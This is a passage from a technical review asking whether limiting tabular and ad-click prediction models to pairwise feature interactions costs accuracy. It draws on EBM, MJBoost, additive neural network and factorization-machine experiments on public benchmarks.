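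Equal scores do not always mean that pairs are enough. One artificial task, with 10,000 cases, has an answer built from parity functions over two groups of three inputs. Every model in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on it, barely better than guessing. LightGBM did not learn the function, so the gap between it and the EBM is zero, even though the task consists of higher-order interaction. A real table could contain similar structure that none of the current models has found.

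### Decades of comparisons with small neural networks

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 real data sets. Neither type of model was consistently better. The reviewed papers favored the neural network on 27% of the data sets and the GAM on 19%, called them equivalent on 9%, and gave no clear verdict on the rest.

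Doohan and colleagues define GAMs as models without pair terms. Most of the unrestricted models compared with these GAMs were not strong. If strong ones had failed to beat the GAMs, that would be striking evidence for low-order models, since even pairs would then add little. Among the data sets for which papers reported the network's depth, 70% used a network with one hidden layer. The median network had 21 parameters outside the input layer, about as many as one hidden layer of ten to twenty units would have. Only 35% of the data sets came with enough detail to count the parameters, so the true median could be quite different.

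The data sets were also small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven inputs where papers reported the figures, and almost half came from environmental science. With so few inputs and such small networks, a tie shows that GAMs work well in ordinary applied research, particularly in that field, but it does not show what a modern network could learn from the same tables.

Doohan and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the ratio between the errors of GAMs and neural networks. In older studies, GAMs did better on small data sets and neural networks did somewhat better on large ones, but both differences faded in recent years. The strongest pattern was that results from the same paper resembled each other. In the main analyses, differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation that the recorded characteristics left unexplained. Papers differ in both subject matter and methods,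 but we would expect this pattern if the results depended heavily on how much care each team put into each model.

### Where the EBM stands among interpretable models

If interpretable models in general were far behind, the EBM might be a poor representative of them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* on 216 real data sets, 137 for regression and 79 for yes-or-no classification. They compared nine regression methods and seven classification methods, with up to 50 tuning trials for each method and data set.

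The EBM ranked first in regression and had a slight edge in classification. Its nearest rival in regression was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The difference between the two was not statistically significant when Billa and colleagues compared raw scores instead of ranks. Symbolic regression has no order cap, since a formula can multiply three or more inputs together, but it was still no more accurate than the EBM overall. However, favoring short formulas seems to have reduced its accuracy on larger data sets, where high-order terms should be easiest to estimate.

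The study also included nearest-neighbour methods and single decision trees up to six levels deep, which can model interactions among more than two features. The EBM outranked them in regression, but none of them is as strong as tuned boosted trees or a large neural network. The results therefore support using the EBM to represent low-order models, but they do not measure how much accuracy models lose when limited to pairs.

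Kraus and colleagues had earlier reported that IGANN, a GAM made of neural networks, could outperform the EBM on some of the same data. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study running the EBM without interactions. If they are right, the EBM was less accurate in that study because its order had been lowered from two to one.

### Why regression shows a larger gap

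Billa and colleagues and the TabArena standings both show clearer differences between models on regression than on classification. In the 216-data-set study, regression methods formed distinct tiers, while most classifiers overlapped in performance. Simple characteristics of a data set, such as its size and how nearly linear it is, explained 64% of the variation in difficulty between regression data sets but only 28% between classification data sets. The researchers suggest that classes overlap differently from one data set to another, so a classifier's success depends on where it draws boundaries and how well it estimates probabilities. They again found no clear ranking when they used a score based on probabilities, so the usual yes-or-no scoring does not explain why classifiers were hard to rank.

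The pairwise limit could plausibly reduce accuracy more on regression than on classification, for at least two reasons. One is that a numerical target carries more information per case. A house's sale price of $612,000 is more informative than the label "expensive", so the same number of cases may be enough to estimate a subtle three-way effect on the price but not on the label.

Some of the regression gap may also come from a poor choice of output scale, as in the protein data, rather than from a need to model many inputs jointly. Regression models often add their terms in the target's own units, where effects that multiply a price or a quantity appear as high-order interactions. Boosted deep trees can approximate such products without a change of scale. The published ratings do not test this explanation.

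The 13 regression data sets may also happen to be hard for EBMs. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 44 regression data sets, could help settle this, but the standings Cheng and colleagues report for it do not include the EBM.

### Results that would count against each view

The small difference in classification error between the EBM and LightGBM supports the view that pairs are mostly enough. That view would be weaker if the regression gap persisted on many more tables even when the EBM had more pairs and a suitable output scale. A harder test would be to pretrain a model that can use only single inputs and pairs. If it did no better than boosted trees, the lead that current pretrained models have over those trees would depend on higher-order terms. If it kept most of that lead, the advantage would come mainly from learning better single-input curves and pair terms.

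If hard tasks depend on many inputs jointly, the accuracy gap should be larger on harder tables. Low accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. In Krishnamoorthy's results, predicting reoffending and predicting credit card default are among the tasks with the lowest AUCs, at about 0.73 and 0.78, yet the EBM and LightGBM are level on both. Those outcomes probably depend heavily on chance and on facts missing from the table, which no interaction among the recorded columns can supply. A better test would train both models on growing samples of the same large table. It would support the idea that hard tasks need many inputs jointly if the gap kept widening as cases were added, and count against it if the gap levelled off near zero.

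Wine quality and phoneme are good datasets for testing the view that an interaction's order depends on how the data is described. People who hold this view should be able to use their knowledge of the subject to name, in advance, a few ratios, products or changes of scale that close the pairwise model's accuracy gap. Repeated failure to find any would suggest that some high-order interactions are part of the task under every description a person would naturally use.

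## Whether the limit itself causes the loss

EBMs and LightGBM models also differ in how they grow their trees, go through the inputs and average their results, so the accuracy gap between them does not measure the effect of the limit alone. Experiments that keep the learning method the same and change only the limit isolate its effect better.

### Raising the cap one step at a time

The simplest way to test this with boosted trees is to vary their depth. Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost at maximum depths from one to five, tuned each depth separately with 30 random configurations, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

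| Maximum depth | Friedman function (RMSE) | Simulated credit approval (AUC) | Hourly bicycle rentals (RMSE of the logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.423 | 0.745 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.754 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.754 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.754 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.753 | 0.395 |

The Friedman function is a standard test formula with four terms, each using one or two inputs, so it has no interactions above order two. Deeper trees could only add interactions that the function does not contain, and with 2,000 cases they raised the error by up to 36%. *Random Planted Forest* (2020) proposes that gradient boosting succeeds partly because shallow trees leave out high-order terms, which usually take a large amount of data to estimate.

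The bicycle data are real, and their true interaction order is unknown. Increasing the tree depth from one to two brought 93% of the total improvement, but the error at depth two was still 4.6% higher than at depth five. Depth affects slightly more than the interaction order, because a deeper tree can also split on the same two inputs several times and fit their joint effect in finer detail. Using XGBoost's interaction constraints to allow deep trees but restrict each to two inputs would separate the two effects.

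In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) ran a similar experiment with neural networks. They first trained an ordinary network and measured which groups of inputs it combined most strongly. They then built an additive model with one small network for each chosen group, and limited the groups to one, two, three or five inputs. The table shows AUC for Higgs and mean squared error for the other datasets. The last column shows the pairwise NODE-GAM, the model made of chained trees.

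| Data set | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Ordinary network | NODE-GAM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.064 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| California housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.521 |
| Song year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
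| Higgs (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.811 |

Allowing interactions between pairs of inputs improved predictions on five of the six data sets and worsened them on appliance energy use. The largest improvement was on bicycle rentals, where the error fell by two thirds. Raising the limit above pairs made little difference on bicycle rentals until order five, which made predictions worse, but it further improved predictions on the other four data sets that had benefited from pairs. In most rows, going from one input to two changed the error more than all the later steps combined.

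The ordinary network beat every version of the additive one only on song year and Higgs. In Enouen and Liu's own table, NODE-GAM beat the fifth-order network on both data sets using nothing above pairs, so part of the fifth-order network's shortfall must come from how it chose and fitted its terms. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the two data sets contain important interactions among more than five inputs.

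### A model whose cap can be switched on and off

The most detailed evidence comes from MJBoost, the boosting method of Cheon and colleagues. Each of its units passes a sum of one-input curves through another curve:

h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + …)

Training fits both the inner curves φ and the outer curve g. The unit is additive if g is a straight line; otherwise, its inputs can all interact. Some interactions need more than one unit, such as the product of two inputs, which needs two because it is a difference between two squares.

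MJBoost fits one unit per round to the residuals of the units before it. To fit a unit, it starts from a rough guess at the inner sum and fits the outer curve to that sum. It then holds the outer curve fixed, adjusts all the inner curves together, and alternates between the two steps. Each round adds 30% of the new unit's output to the prediction. A unit may use up to twelve inputs, and MJBoost uses cross-validation to choose, among other things, whether to drop inputs that contribute little to the unit.

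Cheon and colleagues capped the model at order two by allowing each unit only two inputs, and changed nothing else. The table shows how much the test RMSE rose on the seven data sets they used to develop the method. The last column compares the full model with an EBM, which has the same cap but is trained differently.

| Data set | Full MJBoost (RMSE) | Units of two inputs | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
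| California housing | 0.446 | +5.1% | +3.7% |
| Power plant output | 3.281 | +2.9% | +1.9% |
| Abalone | 2.075 | +2.0% | +2.9% |
| Airfoil noise | 1.311 | +64.7% | +47.3% |
| Concrete strength | 4.121 | +2.8% | −0.1% |
| Diabetes | 54.68 | about 0% | −0.2% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.331 | +31.6% | +31.3% |
| Average | | +15.6% | +12.4% |

The average increase of 15.6% is not close to the increase on any single data set. Airfoil noise and energy efficiency account for almost 90% of the average, and the median increase is 2.9%. The increases on abalone and concrete are small enough to be due to chance.

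The EBM results suggest that 15.6% somewhat overestimates the loss caused by the cap. On airfoil noise, the EBM's error was 47% above the full model's, compared with 65% for MJBoost with two-input units. Both models can use any pair, so at least 17 of those 65 percentage points come from how well the two-input units learn pairs. On energy efficiency, the two capped models have almost exactly the same error, which makes a real loss of about 31% much more convincing.

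Cheon and colleagues also removed all the units, which leaves a GAM, and the error rose by 75.7% on average. Pairs therefore recovered about four fifths of the reduction in error that interactions of all orders provided, even though two of the data sets have strong higher-order effects.

### Targets whose order is known

With artificial data, researchers know the true interaction order and can keep the noise small. Cheon and colleagues generated eight inputs, made the target depend on the first k of them, and trained models on 3,000 cases. Each target was the exponential of a sum of curves, the sine of such a sum, or a plain product. The table gives each model's error as a fraction of the target's standard deviation, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1.

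| Target | k | Variance above pairs | MJBoost | MJBoost, terms above pairs deleted | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 0% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Exponential | 3 | 3% | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential | 6 | 10% | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine | 3 | 88% | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Product | 3 | 100% | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product | 4 | 100% | 0.286 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
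| Product | 6 | 100% | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

The first row is a control. With two inputs the cap does not reduce accuracy, but the EBM's error is still 2.7 times MJBoost's, because MJBoost's smooth curves fit a smooth target better than the EBM's steps do. At k = 3 the ratio rises to twelve, and deleting the higher-order terms from MJBoost has nearly the same effect as using an EBM. The cap causes this increase by excluding terms that account for only 3% of the variance.

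These targets favour MJBoost, since a single unit can represent the exponential or the sine of a sum exactly. Products are harder for it. Because the inputs are centred on zero, pairs of inputs explain none of the variation in these products, as with the three-input product discussed earlier. MJBoost learned the product of three inputs well, but with six inputs its error was 0.823, close to the error from guessing. The accuracy gap on that target is small even though its true order is six, because 3,000 cases were too few for the unrestricted model as well.

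### How terms with 0.8% of the variance can matter

Cheon and colleagues then trained MJBoost on 35 regression tasks from the public benchmark OpenML-CTR23 and split each fitted model into the terms of the functional ANOVA. This split requires computing the model's average output with one or two inputs held fixed. For most unrestricted models, computing these averages exactly would require an enormous number of input combinations. It is easy for MJBoost because the other inputs affect each unit only through the sum of their inner curves.

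For example, suppose a unit counts how many of three yes-or-no inputs A, B and C are yes, and its outer curve gives 1 for a count of three and 0 otherwise. If each input is yes half the time, B and C together add 0, 1 or 2 to the count with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average output is therefore 0.25 when A is yes and 0 when A is no. The overall average is 0.125, so A's main effect is +0.125 when A is yes and -0.125 when it is no. With more inputs, the software builds up the distribution of the sum one input at a time, without listing every combination. The calculation treats the inputs as independent, even where they are correlated in the data.

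On the 35 tasks, deleting every term beyond main effects and pairs from MJBoost's predictions raised the test RMSE by a median of 4.1%, and by more than 250% on four tasks. The error rose even though main effects and pairs together reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance of the predictions.

The two findings fit together because variance shares and error ratios have different baselines. A share compares the deleted terms with everything the model predicts, while the error ratio compares them with what the full model still gets wrong. Let N be the share of the target's variance that the full model fails to predict, which is mostly noise if the model is good, and let D be the share that the deleted terms supplied. If the deleted part is unrelated to the full model's errors, the two add up, and the RMSE grows by a factor of

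√((N + D) / N)

With D fixed at 0.8%, the result depends entirely on N:

| Variance the full model leaves unexplained | Rise in RMSE after losing 0.8% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 200% |

Real tasks cover this whole range. On a task about wages in 1988, even the best model leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained, and MJBoost, the EBM and tuned LightGBM have practically the same error. At the other end, on a task of predicting a video game's frame rate, the full model leaves less than 0.002% of the variance unexplained. Deleting its higher-order terms multiplied the RMSE by about 21, but the added squared error is only about 0.7% of the target's variance.

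For the other three tasks with large percentage increases in error, the amount of added error varies more than the percentages do. By the same rough calculation, the added squared error is about 0.005% of the target's variance for a ship's propulsion plant, 4% for auction verification and 50% for video conversion time. Most people would call only the last target strongly high-order.

A loss of 0.7% matters to someone who needs the exact frame rate, but not to someone who only wants to know what drives it. Part of the interaction may come from the output scale, since a faster graphics card plausibly multiplies the frame rate instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

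The arithmetic also helps explain why the cap seems to reduce accuracy less in classification. Yes-or-no outcomes are often very noisy given the recorded inputs, so missing a small share of the signal barely changes the score. On 32 binary tasks, the median difference in log-loss between MJBoost and the EBM was 0.1%. One of these tasks is to predict whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. Winning depends on three squares together, yet the EBM ranked the boards perfectly (AUC 1.000) and had a lower log-loss than MJBoost. Pairwise interactions were enough because the model only has to separate the boards that can occur at the end of a game.

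MJBoost did better than the EBM on eight of the eleven tasks with more than two classes, but a large gain does not always come from modeling higher-order interactions. Its log-loss was 73% lower than the EBM's on a task of predicting which way a balance tips, where the answer depends on which side has the larger product of weight and distance. Taking logarithms turns that comparison into a sum of four curves, so even an additive model could classify every case correctly. LightGBM, which has no limit on interaction order, had by far the highest log-loss of the three.

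### Deleting terms and training without them

The median rise of 4.1% probably overstates the loss caused by the cap, because deletion usually overstates it. The next table compares two ways of getting a model of order two. All figures are multiples of the full MJBoost model's RMSE. The deletion figures come from a single test split, as do both figures for airfoil noise and King County house prices. The others are averages over ten splits.

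| Task | Higher-order terms deleted | EBM, trained with pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Video game frame rate | 21 | 7.0 |
| Video conversion time | 13 | 6.1 |
| Auction verification | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Ship propulsion plant | 3.5 | 17 |
| Airfoil noise | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| King County house prices | 1.04 | 1.05 |

On airfoil noise, training under the cap avoided almost 90% of the squared error that deletion added.

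Correlated inputs are a likely reason. Take three inputs that are each −1 or +1, and suppose that B and C always agree in the data. A model could learn the formula A × B × C, which predicts correctly. The functional ANOVA averages as if the inputs were independent, so it classifies the whole formula as a three-way interaction, and deleting all terms above pairs leaves only a constant. But B × C is always 1 in this data, so the formula always equals A. A model trained with an order cap of one would learn to predict from A alone and lose no accuracy. The airfoil data may contain a milder correlation of this kind, since a longer wing section grows a thicker layer of slow air along its surface, and both the section's length and the layer's thickness are inputs.

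On the propulsion plant task, by contrast, MJBoost still has only about a fifth of the EBM's error after deletion, although both models then consist of curves and surfaces. Interaction order therefore doesn't explain most of MJBoost's lead. The EBM even beat tuned LightGBM there, so both tree methods seem poorly suited to a target that smooth curves fit almost perfectly.

The headline comparison between MJBoost and the EBM calls for caution because it doesn't isolate the effect of higher-order interactions. MJBoost's RMSE was 29.1% lower on average (a geometric mean) over the 35 tasks, but the median reduction was 6%. Its lead also reflects smoother curves, better treatment of inputs with many categories, and more tuning, since the EBM ran on default settings. With its higher-order terms deleted, MJBoost still beat the EBM on 16 of the 35 tasks.

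A capped model could in principle match the better of the two results in the table. On the first four tasks, even that result has at least three and a half times the full model's error. The cap therefore seems to reduce accuracy substantially on a few nearly noise-free tasks, unless a different output scale or a better pairwise learner can reduce that error.

### Adding terms above pairs

Other researchers have started from a pairwise model and added to it. Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*, fitted curves and pairs first, froze them, and then trained a LightGBM model with access to all the inputs on whatever error remained. Enouen and Liu extended NODE-GAM from pairs to triples. Together with the earlier experiments, this gives several estimates of what the pairwise limit costs on the same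 California housing data:

| Method | Pairwise model compared with | Extra RMSE under the pairwise limit |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Same model plus one term for all inputs | 1–2% |
| MJBoost | Units of up to eight inputs | 5% |
| Enouen and Liu's networks | Groups of up to five inputs | 5% |
| NODE-GAM | Triples | 13% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about ten on the same data set. In Enouen and Liu's experiments, NODE-GAM limited to pairwise interactions already beat their fifth-order network, yet it improved the most when three-way interactions were allowed. A method that fits its terms poorly can understate the accuracy lost to the limit, because it would not have used higher-order terms well.

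One of the triples combines latitude, longitude and population. The population column counts people in a census block, and blocks are smaller in cities, so what a high count indicates depends on location. On the rural northern coast, a high count indicates a denser area and higher prices. Dividing the count by the block's area might capture some of this interaction in a single input.

Watanabe and colleagues also found that restricting the curves can help more than adding terms. Requiring predicted prices to rise steadily with income and two other inputs lowered the test error by 4.4%, while adding the unrestricted term lowered it by 1.1%. On a survey of café customers, the unrestricted term lowered the error by 0.4%.

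### Choosing better terms

An EBM might also fall behind because it includes the wrong pairs. Its selection method, FAST, scores each pair with a crude four-quadrant model and cannot detect triples. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces FAST with TabDistill, which uses TabPFN, a pretrained tabular model, to choose the interactions. For each case, TabDistill masks different combinations of inputs and uses the changes in TabPFN's predictions to estimate which groups of inputs act jointly. The groups that appear most often across cases become terms in an EBM.

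Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked nine selection methods, seven of them variants of TabDistill, by the EBM's accuracy. The table gives average ranks for mean absolute error on the regression tasks, where lower is better. RuleFit takes its interactions from the rules in a random forest.

| Interaction terms allowed | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
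|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |

Better selection helps most when the model is limited to one or two interactions. With eight, much of the advantage over FAST is gone, probably because all the methods have included the important ones. Data sets with fewer than ten inputs have at most 36 pairs, so results on them are weak evidence about tables with many inputs, where selection is harder.

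Better terms also did not remove the gap to the pretrained model, TabPFN. In a comparison of six models on regression tasks, the EBM with four TabDistill terms had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN at 1.63. These ranks do not measure the size of the remaining error difference.

In one example, Jia and colleagues predicted the price of used Fiat 500 cars with ten interaction terms. The RMSE was 714 with terms chosen by TabDistill and 735 with terms chosen by FAST. Half of TabDistill's terms involved three or more inputs, so the 3% improvement reflects both better selection and higher-order terms. One of these terms combines latitude, longitude and the type of car. In the north-east, the median price was the highest of the four regions for ordinary models and the lowest for sport models.

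### What higher order costs in explanation

A small gain in accuracy has to be weighed against how much harder the model becomes to check. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, measured both for additive neural networks of different orders. Each of their explanations is a set of inputs that, if held fixed, provably guarantees the same prediction however the other inputs change within a small range, and the aim is to find the smallest such set. For a NAM, which has no interactions, the number of checks needed to find it grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They prove that allowing interactions of even a small fixed order makes the problem as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an unrestricted network.

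To keep the search manageable, they also limited how far interactions could link up. If one term combines hour and temperature and another combines temperature and humidity, all three inputs belong to one group, and the search has to treat them together. They trained three such models on a version of the bicycle data with twelve inputs:

| Order | Largest group | Accuracy | Average size of explanation | Average time per explanation | Cases solved within an hour |
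|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 inputs | 91.63% | 2.82 inputs | 4 minutes | almost all |
| 3 | 5 inputs | 91.80% | 2.90 inputs | 15 minutes | almost all |
| 4 | 6 inputs | 92.95% | 3.37 inputs | 58 minutes | 32% |

Accuracy rises with the order limit, but larger groups also allow more pairs. A model with every possible pair and no triples reached 92.32%, better than the third-order model, so extra pairs could account for roughly half of the gain from order two to order four.

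On 3,476 test cases, the third-order model got about six more right than the second-order model, and the fourth-order model got about 46 more. Explanations for the fourth-order model took 14 times as long on average as those for the second-order model, even counting only the cases that the search could solve. For a NAM without interactions, an explanation took less than two seconds.

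## Recommendation and advertising models with explicit feature crosses

Engineers who build advertising and recommendation systems have spent more than fifteen years designing models whose interaction order they can set. These models mainly predict click-through rate, the probability that a person will click on an ad or another item. Most inputs are categories, such as the user's city, the advertiser, the device and the hour. Each of these is a field, and each value a field can take is a feature, so every case has one active feature per field. A feature cross is a term that multiplies two or more features, or the learned numbers that represent them.

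### Combinations that rarely repeat

Most of the research uses two public data sets. Criteo has 46 million cases and 39 fields from a week of ad clicks, and Avazu has 40 million cases and 24 fields from ten days. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* that services with many users generally consider an AUC gain of 0.001 worthwhile, though a difference that small would hardly matter in the tables in earlier sections.

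Even with so many cases, most combinations of features never occur. *Towards Deeper, Lighter and Interpretable Cross Network for CTR Prediction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Criteo with about 1.09 million features in total, which allows some 500 billion pairs of features from different fields. Each case contains 741 pairs, so the 36.7 million training cases contain at most 27 billion different pairs, or about 5% of those possible. For triples, the same calculation gives at most about three in a million. A model with a separate weight for every combination would therefore have no training data for nearly all of its weights.

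### The factorization machine

Steffen Rendle's factorization machine (FM), introduced in 2010, avoids learning a separate weight for each pair. It gives each feature i an embedding vᵢ, which is a short list of k learned numbers, and uses the dot product of two embeddings as the weight of the pair:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, the last sum covers each pair once, and the score is on the log-odds scale. The model can estimate the joint effect of a city and an advertiser that never appear together in the training data, because it learns each one's embedding from the other pairs in which that feature appears. No term involves more than two fields, so the model has order two.

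With n active features, computing the pair terms one by one would take n(n − 1)/2 dot products. A shortcut comes from squaring a sum. The square of a + b + c contains each square once and each product twice, so subtracting the squares and halving the result leaves the sum of the products. Applied to each of the k coordinates of the embeddings, this gives

Σ vᵢ · vⱼ = ½ Σ_f [ (Σᵢ v_if)² − Σᵢ v_if² ]

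where i and j run over the active features and f over the coordinates. Take three active features whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Their sum is 6 and their squares add up to 14, so the formula gives (36 − 14)/2 = 11. Multiplying the pairs directly gives 2 + 3 + 6, which is also 11. The work now grows in proportion to nk instead of n²k. That matters to companies that must score a vast number of ads every second, a constraint that Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *tensorFM*, designed their own model around.

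### Setting a higher order

*Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) extends factorization machines to products of three or more distinct features, using the ANOVA kernel. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) contrasts this with the ordinary polynomial kernel, which also includes terms with repeated features, so some of its third-degree terms, such as x₁²x₂, involve only two features. The sum of the products of all triples can also be computed without listing them, from the sums of the numbers, their squares and their cubes. For 1, 2 and 3, those sums are 6, 14 and 36, and the formula gives (6³ − 3 × 6 × 14 + 2 × 36)/6 = 6, which equals 1 × 2 × 3.

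*Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced DCN, which sets the order by the number of layers. Its cross network joins the embeddings of all the active features into one long vector x₀. In the revised version, DCN-V2, each layer then computes

x_(l+1) = x₀ ⊙ (W x_l + b) + x_l

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and W and b are learned. As in the ladder networks described earlier, each layer raises the polynomial degree by only one, so L layers limit the order to L + 1. Adding x_l keeps the lower-degree terms.

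xDeepFM (2018) also raises the interaction order by one per layer. Its compressed interaction network multiplies whole embeddings together and condenses the products into a few vectors by taking weighted sums.

Stacking pairwise layers makes the order grow much faster. Each layer of *Wukong*, a model from Meta (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), applies a factorization machine to the previous layer's output, while a parallel block passes on linear combinations of that output. Layer i can therefore contain interactions of every order from 1 to 2ⁱ, and five layers reach order 32. But each layer also includes a small ordinary network and a normalization step, either of which can make all of its inputs interact, so 2ⁱ limits only the order of the explicit multiplications and not that of the whole function.

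### What each order adds

*FCN* (Li, Li et al., 2024) compares an ordinary deep neural network (DNN) with models that use only explicit crosses. The table shows some of the results. FwFM and FmFM are factorization machines that also learn how strongly each pair of fields interacts.

| Model | Order | Criteo AUC | Criteo log-loss | Avazu AUC | Avazu log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.7933 | 0.4567 | 0.7774 | 0.3815 |
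| FM | 2 | 0.8086 | 0.4431 | 0.7887 | 0.3753 |
| FwFM | 2 | 0.8112 | 0.4407 | 0.7906 | 0.3744 |
| FmFM | 2 | 0.8122 | 0.4399 | 0.7857 | 0.3763 |
| Higher-order FM | above 2 | 0.8107 | 0.4411 | 0.7891 | 0.3754 |
| Cross network, DCN | above 2 | 0.8059 | 0.4456 | 0.7839 | 0.3779 |
| Cross network, DCN-V2 | above 2 | 0.8127 | 0.4392 | 0.7882 | 0.3748 |
| Crosses from xDeepFM | above 2 | 0.8127 | 0.4393 | 0.7894 | 0.3742 |
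| DNN | no limit | 0.8140 | 0.4380 | 0.7927 | 0.3721 |

Moving from first-order to pairwise models raised AUC by 0.015 on Criteo and 0.011 on Avazu. The best of the higher-order models beat the best pairwise model by only 0.0005 on Criteo and scored 0.0012 lower on Avazu. The original DCN's cross network did worse than a plain factorization machine on both data sets, despite its higher order.

The higher-order FM gives the most direct comparison, because it is a factorization machine with added higher-order terms. Those terms added 0.0021 on Criteo and 0.0004 on Avazu. Weighting the pairs of fields, as FwFM does, added 0.0026 and 0.0019 while keeping interactions pairwise. A plain factorization machine leaves some pairwise signal unused, so the gap between it and a higher-order model overstates the accuracy lost by limiting a model to pairwise interactions.

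Always predicting Criteo's average click rate of 26% would give a log-loss of about 0.573. Logistic regression achieves 86% of the DNN's improvement over this baseline, and the factorization machine achieves 96%.

Two models in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark are closer to a matched pair. The field-aware factorization machine (FFM) gives each feature a different embedding for each field it can interact with, and ONN feeds the pair products of an FFM into an unrestricted network. ONN had a higher AUC than the FFM on both Criteo (0.8148 versus 0.8113) and Avazu (0.7992 versus 0.7931). Gains of 0.0035 and 0.0061 are large by the industry's standard, although log-loss fell by only about 1%. On Avazu, the FFM had about the same AUC as a plain DNN (0.7928).

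### How far tuning moves the same numbers

Careless tuning of a baseline can create an AUC gap of a few thousandths, as large as the one between the FFM and ONN. Zhu and colleagues ran more than 7,000 experiments to tune 24 models on the same data splits. For four published models, they compared the settings from the original papers with retuned settings. Retuning raised AUC by 0.0042 to 0.0052 on Criteo and by 0.0026 to 0.0066 on Avazu.

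Data preparation also affects AUC. The plain factorization machine has an AUC of 0.7887 on Avazu in Li and colleagues' results and 0.7769 in Mazzetto and colleagues' results. This difference is about as large as the gain Li and colleagues report from order one to order two. The papers use different splits, embedding sizes and rules for merging rare categories, so it makes sense to compare orders only within one study.

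Random starting values matter less. *Towards a Unified Framework of Optimal Input-Side Dimensional Configuration for Deep CTR* (2026) reports standard deviations over five runs of at most 0.0005 on Criteo and 0.0006 on Avazu for the PEP model. If two models had the same data and similar tuning, a gain of 0.002 is therefore probably real, but a gain of 0.0005 might not be.

Tuning effort was uneven even in the open benchmark. On Criteo with small embeddings, the factorization machine had 9 runs and xDeepFM had 106. Complex models have more settings to search, but the imbalance could still add slightly to their lead.

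### The network alongside the crosses

Companies rarely need to lose accuracy to an order cap, because most of these designs combine the crosses with an ordinary DNN. DeepFM is a factorization machine with a DNN beside it, and the full versions of DCN, DCN-V2 and xDeepFM also include one. The complete model then has no limit on its order, even if its crosses do. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the crosses with and without the DNN, and the table shows the AUC averaged over ten runs.

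| Crosses | Criteo, alone | Criteo, with DNN | Avazu, alone | Avazu, with DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8139 | – | 0.7886 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7937 | 0.8141 | 0.7573 | 0.7888 |
| FM | 0.8085 | 0.8140 | 0.7829 | 0.7891 |
| DCN | 0.8071 | 0.8142 | 0.7853 | 0.7890 |
| xDeepFM | 0.8121 | 0.8142 | 0.7881 | 0.7893 |
| DCN-V2 | 0.8140 | 0.8144 | 0.7893 | 0.7898 |

The models differ by up to 0.020 on Criteo and 0.032 on Avazu without the network, but by 0.0004 and 0.0010 with it, because the network makes up for whatever the crosses leave out. Comparing only the complete models could therefore make single features seem as good as high-order crosses.

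The network's contribution is less clear. The usual explanation is that it learns high-order interactions. *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it also improves the embeddings. When a factorization machine learns from a training example, it moves each active embedding along the sum of the others. Over time the embeddings tend to crowd into a few directions, which limits what their dot products can express. A parallel network also moves them in other directions.

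Adding a parallel network to a factorization machine raised the estimated number of dimensions the embeddings effectively use from 89 to 167 on Avazu and from 70 to 182 on Criteo. AUC rose from 0.7848 to 0.7927 on Avazu and from 0.8025 to 0.8137 on Criteo. The parallel network therefore more than closed the gap between the second-order factorization machine and the higher-order cross network, which alone scored 0.7885 on Avazu and 0.8118 on Criteo.

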